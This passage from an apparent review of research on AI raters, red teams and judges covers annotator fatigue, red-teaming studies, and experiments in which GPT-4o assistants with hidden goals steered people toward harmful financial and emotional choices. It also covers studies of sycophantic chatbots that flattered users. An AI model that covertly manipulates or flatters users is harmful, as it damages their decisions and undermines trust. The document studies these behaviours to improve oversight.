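| **Raters prefer validating replies more as their exposure to distressing content grows** | Each rater's choices and exposure over time, which developers keep private |
| **Models show the validating style mostly in replies about trauma or loneliness, and little in neutral ones** | Answers from public models |
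| **Models trained under different rating conditions differ most on emotional prompts** | Models with known differences in their raters or working conditions |
| **Affected models validate distressed users much more than they redirect them to help or solutions** | The same |
| **Affected models offer support where others give a stock refusal, for example when a user mentions suicidal thoughts** | The same |

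Only the first prediction is about raters. The others are about models' answers, which could show the same pattern if a company had deliberately made its chatbot comforting. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and say that only data on individual raters or a controlled experiment could establish the cause.

Their proposed pilot would check whether the measures are reliable and distinguish emotional prompts from neutral ones, but it would not test the hypothesis. It would compare three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, saved after successive stages of training. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, with 50 prompts each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. One measure is (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1), so a reply with three validating sentences and one that suggests a helpline would score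 2. The pilot could not detect effects of annotator fatigue, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train this model.

The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, little mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. They note that there is little direct evidence about people who rank answers. Distress could affect preference ratings if workers move between ranking and moderation or safety labelling, or if the prompts they rate describe abuse or self-harm. In the first case, a rater's choices should depend on their earlier assignments, and in the second, they should change during a session as the rater sees more sensitive prompts.

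### How often raters contradict themselves

Raters sometimes give very different scores to the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They examined 44 identical repeats in detail, but chose only those with a gap of at least 15 points, so these cases do not show how common such contradictions are. In a second dataset, where raters judged how harmful prompts were, demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of why some raters were more consistent than others. A developer therefore could not easily screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting.

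In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" choices. Raters were more consistent on a different task in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they scored how similar two answers were. Every repeated score fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

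These contradictions might come from fatigue, guessing or a changed opinion. The studies did not compare repeats early in a shift with repeats late in one.

### Speed and agreement over time

A project that labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, shows how difficult it is to identify fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracked three students through seven batches. The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

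The students also worked faster, with the typical gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they sped up most while agreement was still stable, and they spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

Two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence of autopilot, since the final mix of labels in random order would produce runs of about 1.6.

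Timing was more strongly linked to agreement. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and a similar sense of borderline cases. If so, some of the near-perfect agreement came from shared conditions rather than from the tweets. However, the students also spread their work over more days in later batches, as exams approached, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of fatigue or workload.

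People also speed up because they learn the task. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labelling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets, which is probably too early for fatigue to be the cause. Changes in who is annotating can also look like drift. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), participants recruited later failed more quality checks and took longer, so average quality could have fallen even if no individual had got worse.

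### Effort, pay and time pressure

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effects of effort and pay in a randomised experiment. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a correction let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

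Similarly, if safety raters must write an explanation only when they mark an answer as harmful, some may pass answers to save effort.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task, did not improve accuracy. A larger or more attainable reward might have done so. The experiment did not vary basic pay.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. Everyone saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have taken longer to read. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that people who spent more time on the task missed fewer errors, though the slower people may already have been more careful. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

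### Order and position

The item a rater has just seen can affect the next judgment. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found clear evidence of this in three datasets, though a poor item could either raise or lower the next score. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. If each rater sees the items in a different random order, these effects make individual scores noisier but do not consistently favour any item.

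An answer's position on the screen can also affect preference ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer. Raters may have remembered the second answer better, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) separated these explanations by showing 10% of its comparisons again with the answers swapped. Raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so position had little effect. Neither result shows whether position affects tired raters more.

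### Rising standards on Arena

The largest study of changes in preference rating itself, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that people became harder to please but not worse at choosing between models. It analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month.

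Individual voters also became harsher over time. Among 24,508 voters who took part for at least a month, the share rose by 1.9 points a month when the researchers compared each voter with themselves. They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

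Fatigue is unlikely to explain why votes became harsher, because newcomers' first votes also became harsher from month to month. The researchers think people had got used to better AI. Voters did not judge more harshly right after seeing a strong model, so any such change in standards was gradual.

This drift matters more for absolute judgments, such as whether an answer is acceptable, than for the pairwise choices that usually train reward models. But voters could have become fonder of agreeable answers even though the stronger model's share of wins stayed steady.

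### Reviewing more and more AI work

Programmers who check AI-written code also change their behaviour over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by AI agents to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

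Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. But the AI agents received updates during the study, and their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in comments to less careful checking, though better code would also attract fewer comments. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time waiting in a queue. Planting known faults in some of the code would show whether reviewers had started to miss more.

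*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines volume more directly, using public code for AI research. For contributors who submitted unusually many changes, the share that another person formally reviewed fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, the review rate fell less, to about 40%, so part of the overall decline came from changes in which projects were active. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported fatigue from the extra reviewing, and shallow and missed reviews. This suggests that heavy workloads can reduce scrutiny, but the finding may not apply to preference raters, who choose between two pieces of work rather than deciding whether to accept one.

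### What a tired rater might prefer

Fatigue could simply make raters careless. If a fifth of their choices became random, an answer that would otherwise win 70% of comparisons would win 66%. The reward gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.66, but the same answer would still score higher.

Fatigue would distort the results more if it shifted raters' preferences consistently than if it only added random errors. Tired raters might choose the longer answer because length suggests thoroughness, or the shorter one because it is easier to read. They might choose the agreeable answer because deciding whether the user is wrong takes work. They might also stop reading once the first answer seems good enough, although randomizing the order of the answers would keep this from favouring any particular kind of answer.

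None of the studies described here tested these possibilities by comparing the same raters' choices when tired and when rested. Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when objecting took more effort, which supports part of the argument about agreeable answers, but their result did not involve fatigue. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tested a system that assigns work according to mood and fatigue, but it used simulated workers programmed to tire as they labeled more, so the test cannot show how real people's judgments change.

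### An experiment with random order and repeated pairs

A fairly simple experiment could test whether fatigue changes preferences. Each rater would work two long shifts a few days apart, judging pairs of answers in random order so that later pairs were no harder on average. Twenty test pairs would appear in both shifts, near the start of one and near the end of the other. Each test pair would have an agreeable answer and a plain one of the same length. Whether a rater saw a pair early or late the first time would be random, to balance the effects of memory and practice. The answers would swap sides on the repeat.

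If raters chose the agreeable answer 50% of the time early in a shift and 55% late in it, fatigue or something else about long shifts would be biasing their choices. If the share stayed the same but raters contradicted themselves more late in the shift, the effect would be random error. Measuring that increase requires knowing how often rested raters contradict themselves, so a few other pairs would appear early in both shifts.

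If about four in five repeated choices matched, 630 repeated pairs would usually be enough to detect the 5-point change. That would take about 32 people, each judging the 20 test pairs twice, or more people if the effect of fatigue varied widely between them. Pairs of one long and one short answer could test for a preference for length in the same way.

To test the effect of conditions that a whole team shares, researchers would need to assign teams to those conditions at random, with enough teams for a fair comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, but warn that such studies could retraumatise people and need ethical review. A developer whose raters already handle distressing material could instead run a test without exposing anyone to more of it. It could give some teams, chosen at random, longer breaks or a larger share of neutral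 prompts, and then compare all the teams' choices on the same test pairs.

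## Red teams and the detection of manipulation

Members of a red team have to find harmful answers themselves, whereas raters judge the answers that a developer gives them. A red team member's background could affect which answers they can provoke and which they recognise as harmful. People who don't know that the model they are talking to is manipulative are in a weaker position than a red team to notice manipulation, because the model may change their minds before they have any reason to be suspicious.

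### Testers and raters from the groups under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) separated the task of provoking harm from the task of recognising it. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed model. Each tester tried to make the model break an assigned safety rule. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, testers also had a group to target, such as Asian men. About half of the attacks on each group came from its own members. Two raters then judged whether the model had broken the rule in each conversation. These raters usually belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it.

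Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper gives the outsiders' rate for both rules combined as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits the separate results. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations.

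The raters' written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often accepted a disclaimer or a partial refusal as a reason to pass the reply. Hate speech has no answer key, so the extra flags do not prove that members were more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members' judgments should have priority because they are the people such replies harm.

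Testers were not significantly better at provoking harmful replies about their own group. This may be because detailed instructions told them which rule to attack, whom to target and how adversarial to be. Weidinger and colleagues note that specialists may struggle to use their expertise under such constraints, and testers may have similar trouble using their personal experience.

Some disagreements between raters had nothing to do with identity, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule, or whether a tester who had tricked the model was to blame for its reply. When two raters' scores were far apart, a third read their reasons and gave another rating. Overall agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.50. Clearer instructions could settle questions such as the one about fiction, regardless of who the raters are.

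### What red teams look for

In earlier red teams that recorded demographics, most testers were White, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that such teams may miss harms outside their own experience. They compared the topics of their own red team's conversations with those from two red teams with more open-ended instructions, one run by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and with conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly.

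Anthropic's testers concentrated on crime, help with malicious acts and explicit stories. Testers at DEF CON spent more time on passwords and personal data. Advice and recommendations were the topic of 30% of the conversations that users had flagged, but of about 1% or less of each red team's conversations.

Users may flag a reply because it is useless rather than dangerous, so a red team need not reproduce their complaints. The software may also have grouped the conversations partly by style. Still, a gap this wide suggests that red teams with quite different members and instructions can neglect the same everyday problems.

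### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave testers more freedom than STAR did. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard such people as less able than graduates of the capital's leading universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice, and judged the replies. In total, the participants made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as unclear.

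A search for offensive words would have missed much of what they found. The most common problem, which they marked 35 times, was an unstated assumption that regional graduates were inferior. In 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. In 17, it added a prejudice that the tester had not mentioned.

In STAR, outsiders seemed more likely than group members to object when a model failed to challenge a prejudiced remark. The Korean testers often objected to such failures, so what members of a group notice may vary with the group and the prejudice. Many of these testers also classed replies that relied on statistics as safe, even when the replies upset them.

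Participants' distress and negative feelings rose by about one standard deviation between the start and end of the task. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said that 45 minutes was too short, and many took pride in work that might protect others like them.

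Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so they cannot show how much of the distress came from being a target of the prejudice and how much from a demanding, unpleasant task, or whether outsiders would have found less. They had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the distress might be greater in an unscreened group. The study shows that a judge's mood can change within a single session, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether participants' judgments changed with it.

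Recognising prejudice did not always stop it from affecting the testers. They had set out to provoke these replies and knew the replies were discriminatory, but some began to wonder whether most people secretly agreed with the chatbot. One explained that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from society's data. After the task, participants also believed that other people valued their group less than they had thought beforehand.

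### Differences between individual testers

Little evidence shows how much success varies among testers. Kim and colleagues report an average of 2.6 successes in 4.1 attempts, and mention one participant who failed every time. That participant may have been unlucky. If every attempt had the same 63% chance of success and everyone made four attempts, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one of 20 testers would fail all four.

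The unsuccessful tester may also have been strict about what counted as a success. This person obtained a reply suggesting that regional graduates "just weren't as sharp as the others", which the researchers list as an example of harmful behaviour. Testers who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), but they may have counted more replies as harmful rather than been better at provoking them. Separate raters would have to judge the replies to tell these explanations apart.

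A researcher would need nearly 100 attempts from each tester to distinguish reliably between one who succeeds 60% of the time and one who succeeds 40% of the time. STAR averaged 37 conversations per tester, too few to rank individuals but probably enough to estimate how widely its 225 testers differ in skill. Because STAR assigned tasks at random, differences in difficulty would largely even out across testers.

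### How employers limit the search

A skilled tester can find only the harms that an employer lets them look for and report. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. Eleven said red-teaming started after the software was built, when fixing a deep flaw would be expensive. One tester's team showed that it could interrupt a weather-prediction system. Managers, who wanted the defending engineers to win the exercise, ordered the team to stop.

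Other employers defined harm in advance. A government project gave an outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and asked him to test whether a chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed only the words on it. Under these rules, a tester who understood a subtle prejudice would have little chance to use that knowledge. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

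Few of the interviewees used research on users to decide what to test. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to shoppers. One interviewee also said that testers who worked closely with developers, and knew how they had trained a model, tended to look for faults where the developers expected them.

Red teaming often went to people with little power to insist on their findings. One project had six junior testers, while 17 senior engineers defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A woman at a technology company described how managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Some of the men who disliked the work had left or changed jobs, and the managers thought women were less likely to quit.

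Departures like these could make a red team less sensitive over time, if the people most disturbed by harmful material are also the quickest to recognise it. Screening out vulnerable applicants, as Kim and colleagues did for good reason, could have the same effect, though neither study tested for it.

Ren and colleagues found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, and five were university researchers, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common these practices are. But they show that a red team can fail to report a harm for reasons unrelated to its members' ability to spot it.

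### Decisions with a covertly manipulative assistant

Red-teamers know that they are looking for bad behaviour, unlike the 233 people studied by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Some made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario was hypothetical and had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful financial option, for example, had a low initial price but subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget.

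Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

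| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial, switched to a harmful option** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Financial, switched to the best option** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional, switched to a harmful option** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional, switched to the best option** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral assistant, but the figures in the table fit the paper's reported effect sizes. The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices.

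Compared with the neutral assistant, the hidden goal raised the share of people who switched to harmful options by nearly the same amount in financial decisions (33 points) as in emotional ones (30 points). Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate in financial decisions because more of them switched to harmful options there, but that was also true with the neutral assistant.

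### Weak evidence on who is susceptible

Before the experiment, participants answered questions about their age, sex, education, work, personality, self-esteem, social support, attitudes to AI and susceptibility to common forms of online deception. Only two of the links that Sabour and colleagues describe between these traits and participants' decisions were statistically significant. People with lower self-esteem made harmful switches more often in financial decisions, and people who felt more strongly bound by social norms, such as returning favours, did better in emotional decisions.

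Unemployment and trust in AI were associated with more harmful financial choices, and emotional reactivity with more harmful emotional choices, but none of the three associations was statistically significant. The researchers do not discuss personality or social support, which is related to loneliness, as predictors.

These results are a weak basis for choosing judges. The questionnaires covered at least 15 characteristics, and testing each one in both kinds of decision would produce one or two significant results by chance, about as many as the study found. A link between low self-esteem and harmful switches also does not show that manipulation works better on people with low self-esteem, because these people might change their minds more often after talking to any assistant.

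Two features of the design could have hidden real differences between participants. The researchers excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, which may have removed some of the most vulnerable people. They also gave every assistant the participant's personality scores. If a manipulative assistant adapted well to each person, people with different personalities could have been equally easy to influence, but for different reasons.

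### Suspicion without resistance

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In financial decisions, 98% found the neutral assistant helpful, compared with 87% for the one with only a hidden goal and 79% for the one that also had a list of tactics. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly whether the assistant had ulterior motives, but some mentioned signs of them in their comments. The table compares these remarks with the harmful choices.

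| | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | Switched to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial, hidden goal** | 13.2% | 61.4% |
| **Financial, hidden goal and tactics** | 28.9% | 59.6% |
| **Emotional, hidden goal** | 8.1% | 42.3% |
| **Emotional, hidden goal and tactics** | 9.7% | 41.5% |

In financial decisions, more people voiced suspicion about the assistant that used listed tactics than about the other manipulative assistant (11 versus roughly five), but harmful choices were about as common with both. The groups were small, and some participants may have become suspicious only after choosing. Others may have noticed something without mentioning it.

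Group percentages cannot show whether the people who noticed the manipulation were the ones who resisted it. If 100 people talk to a manipulative assistant, 30 notice the manipulation and 60 switch to a harmful option, the 30 who noticed could all be among those who switched or all among those who didn't.

| | Harmful switches if noticing makes no difference | Harmful switches if noticing fully protects |
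|---|---|---|
| **30 people who notice** | 18 | 0 |
| **70 people who do not notice** | 42 | 60 |

Both columns add up to 60. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to ask everyone about their suspicions and report choices separately for people who noticed the manipulation and people who did not. Asking during the conversation would help, since someone who regrets a choice may look back on the assistant more critically.

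### Flattery that seems unbiased

People may also suspect the wrong model. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people viewed flattering chatbots, which affirmed whatever they believed, as unbiased. Participants viewed disagreeable chatbots, which questioned their beliefs, as highly biased.

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, people in the US discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini, and separated chatbots that offered facts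 from those that simply validated or disagreed.

Flattering chatbots, which participants considered unbiased, made people's views more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots made views less extreme and less certain even though participants thought them highly biased, so seeing a chatbot as biased did not make people immune to its influence.

In the third experiment, people's views became more extreme mainly because the chatbot gave them one-sided facts, while they enjoyed it mainly because it validated them. A developer who removed only the validation could therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much less polarising. Raters asked to flag bias in conversations about their own opinions would tend to flag the chatbot that questioned them and pass the one that presented only their side.

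This may be partly because people expect chatbots to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including in cases of deception or illegal behaviour. In one experiment, people who saw the source of flattering advice as objective were also swayed more by it, though being swayed could instead have made the source seem objective.

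People can also miss an error because they lack information. The students whose assistants were always wrong did not become warier unless someone told them the correct answers.

### Manipulation by subject and country

The Google DeepMind experiments on harmful manipulation, with 10,101 participants, give the best evidence of how influence varies by topic. Akbulut and colleagues compared slanted information cards with chatbots that argued for one side. The table shows the percentage of participants who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the view that the chatbot or cards promoted. These percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

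| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investments** | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| **Public policy** | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| **Health supplements** | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The chatbot had its largest effect on investments. In health, only the version instructed to manipulate clearly outperformed the cards. The cards were more persuasive there, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Instructions to manipulate significantly affected switching only in health.

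Participants also rated whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", from 1 to 5. Although it always argued for one side, it averaged about 3.5 for investments and 3.6 for public policy. In health, where it was least effective, it averaged about 2.6. This fits the idea that people resist a chatbot when they notice its bias. But participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, so it may simply have argued badly.

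In the policy conversations, one chatbot had instructions to manipulate and another had only a hidden goal. The first used manipulative cues far more often, but participants rated it only 0.2 points less balanced. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, this small difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants apparently noticed a little of the manipulation, but they switched sides about as often in both groups.

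Some kinds of manipulation may put people off. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt those around them were associated with more change in beliefs. People may find guilt-tripping easier to recognise. Alternatively, the chatbot may have used it because participants were already resisting.

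Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to act on health and public policy, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, even though their existing views strengthened less often. A test that measured only beliefs would have missed this. The policy questions differed by country (India's included farm subsidies, and the UK's included high-speed rail), so the policy results partly compare topics. The health test seems to have used the same supplements in every country, and participants in India still differed. The country comparisons also include people who saw only cards.

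Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their AI literacy and attitudes to AI, and asked those in the investment study about their financial knowledge. Their published comparisons are between subject areas, countries and versions of the chatbot. The same data could show whether people who know more about AI rate a one-sided chatbot as less balanced, and whether people who give it that rating are harder to persuade.

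### Experts and lay raters on manipulative cues

Readers of a conversation often disagree about what counts as manipulation, though they might be expected to notice it more easily than the person taking part. Akbulut and colleagues tested their AI judge on clear examples that outside experts in manipulation and persuasion had labelled, and it was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57% on a harder set, where two people had labelled each reply using written definitions.

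Experts then reviewed a few of the hard examples. They agreed with the lay raters slightly less than chance would predict (an alpha of −0.05) and with the AI judge a little better (0.15). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the AI judge captured a more stable idea of manipulation than the lay raters did, but 0.15 is also very low.

Agreement on ordinary conversations is probably higher, because the hard set contained only replies that an earlier version of the AI judge had flagged, and none that were obviously innocent. But for borderline replies, a developer who asks lay raters to count appeals to guilt or fear may get a very different total from the one experts would give. Using an AI judge instead would not solve the problem, since someone still has to decide whose labels it should match.

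## Methods for choosing, weighting and training judges

Someone has to decide whose labels an AI judge should match and whose preferences a reward model should learn. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that AI researchers should study such questions by experimenting with people. A training method that relies on human judgment can fail because people judge badly, even if the software works. They wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify good judges, and whether training improves people's judgment. A developer can also keep the same judges but weight them differently or change what they see before they decide.

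### Reweighting a panel to match the public

Post-stratification reweights a panel's answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This can change which model wins if, for example, the panel has too few older people.

| | Choose model A | Share of panel | Share of public | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 55** | 56% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| **55 and over** | 38% | 20% | 40% | 2 |

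Model A wins 52.4% of the panel's comparisons (0.80 × 56% + 0.20 × 38%). After reweighting, it wins 48.8% (0.60 × 56% + 0.40 × 38%), so model B wins more often. The margin of error stays at about 1 point. But if the panel had only 200 older people, each would have a weight of 20, and the margin would grow to nearly 3 points, so the developer couldn't tell which model the public preferred.

Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons from each demographic group for HUMAINE, their ranking of 28 models, so that they could rank the models separately for small groups. This would have given small groups too much influence on the overall ranking, so they used post-stratification, weighting the results to match US and UK census data. They estimated a 95.6% probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model. That estimate accounts for chance in the ratings they collected, but not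 for differences between people who take paid studies on Prolific and people who don't.

The main objection to reweighting is that it assumes the older people on a panel answer like the older people who never joined. Suppose 38% of the older people on the panel prefer model A, but half of all older people would never join, and 60% of those prefer A. Then 49% of all older people prefer A, and A has 53% support among the public. The unweighted panel picked the right winner, and reweighting changed it to the wrong one. This worry is realistic, since some older raters struggled with the software for Community Alignment.

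A developer also has to choose which population the ratings should represent. If 80% of a chatbot's users are under 55, the unweighted figure of 52.4% describes the users accurately, while the weighted figure describes the public, many of whom don't use the chatbot. The developer can't use statistics to decide which group's preferences should determine how the chatbot behaves.

### Predicting disagreement instead of averaging it

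Reweighting still produces one winner. Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022). Much of this research then concerned the labelling of toxic comments, and they trained a model to predict how each rater would label a comment. A developer could then specify a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system would combine the jurors' predicted labels into a verdict. The developer had to state whose opinions counted, and could change the jury without collecting new ratings.

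The quality of this kind of jury depends on how accurately a model predicts its members' ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that group labels such as age and gender add little once a model has been given some of a person's own ratings, so predicting a juror well requires ratings from that person.

More recent work predicts the split in opinion without predicting individuals. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to estimate the share of people who would prefer answer B to answer A. One of their methods needs only a single rater's choice for each pair of answers. It gives the AI judge a reward of

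1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted share, and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. If 70% of people prefer B, the average rewards are as follows.

| Predicted share preferring B | Average reward |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.75 |
| **70%** | 0.79 |
| **100%** | 0.70 |

The judge does best by predicting the true share, even though no single rater ever reveals it.

The predictions were still rough, with a typical error of about 28 percentage points for the best version, compared with 33 when the researchers only asked the same model to reason and give a probability. A much simpler method, rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities, reduced the error to 29. Training did raise the judge's rate of agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%. Part of the error was unavoidable because the researchers estimated each true share from only ten votes.

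With 50,000 labels in total, Li and colleagues got better predictions from labeling 50,000 prompts once each than from labeling 5,000 prompts ten times each. The two versions also used different training methods, so the number of prompts may not explain the whole difference. A developer who collects only one label per prompt also can't check how far raters agree about the same answers.

A more serious problem is that the labels came from a Gemini model, not people, with the model playing a randomly chosen persona each time. The AI judges therefore learned to predict how opinions vary among Gemini's characters, which may differ from how they vary among people. The researchers tested one judge on human ratings from another dataset, where it agreed with people 73% of the time. But that test only measured whether the judge picked the same answer as people, not whether it correctly predicted the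 size of the minority.

A developer who could perfectly predict a 70–30 split would still have to decide how to handle it. The chatbot could give everyone the majority's answer, vary its answers, or ask users what they want.

### Screening judges

The evidence so far suggests that screening judges for personality would achieve little. In the student experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's success rate fell by only 3.9 points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, and the total score on their persuadability questionnaire predicted persuasion no better.

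If need-for-cognition scores follow a bell curve and persuasion falls in a straight line as they rise, a developer who kept the top-scoring half of applicants would reduce persuasion by about 3 points. Keeping only the top tenth would reduce it by about 7 points, but the developer would need ten applicants for each judge kept. Applicants who knew what the questionnaire was for could also overstate how much they enjoy hard thinking.

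Screening judges for expertise is more promising where a question calls for specialist knowledge, but developers should test that expertise instead of asking judges to rate their own. Students who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to mislead. Physicians and trained writers notice things that other people miss, although experts in some fields barely agree with each other.

Judges who aren't trying are the easiest to screen out. In HUMAINE, an AI model monitored conversations in real time for one-word replies, repeated messages and other signs of low effort. It told participants how to do better, and those who received three warnings had to leave. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants. The method gives careless people a chance to improve and doesn't depend on whether their opinions are unusual, but it can't detect someone who writes long messages and then picks a winner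 at random.

### Feedback and training

Telling judges when they had been misled had a much larger effect than need for cognition. Among students who were confident and right, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 48% without feedback and 21% with it. A developer could not realistically match that 27-point drop by selecting judges for need for cognition, because the judges would have to score about seven standard deviations above average.

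The comparison is rough. The 27 points separate randomly assigned groups in one experiment, where the assistant was always wrong. The 3.9 points come from a correlation in three experiments, some with feedback and some without, where assistants were often right. Feedback also taught students which assistant to trust rather than how to recognise a false argument. Students who had received feedback were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a previously reliable assistant.

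A developer could reduce that danger by planting known errors at unpredictable points in the judges' work. If judges know the model is right half the time, they can't use its record to predict whether the next answer is right, so they have to weigh the argument. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, true arguments had a larger advantage over false ones when assistants were right half the time than when they were always wrong. But the comparison between half-right and always-right assistants was inconclusive, so the benefit of planted errors still needs to be tested.

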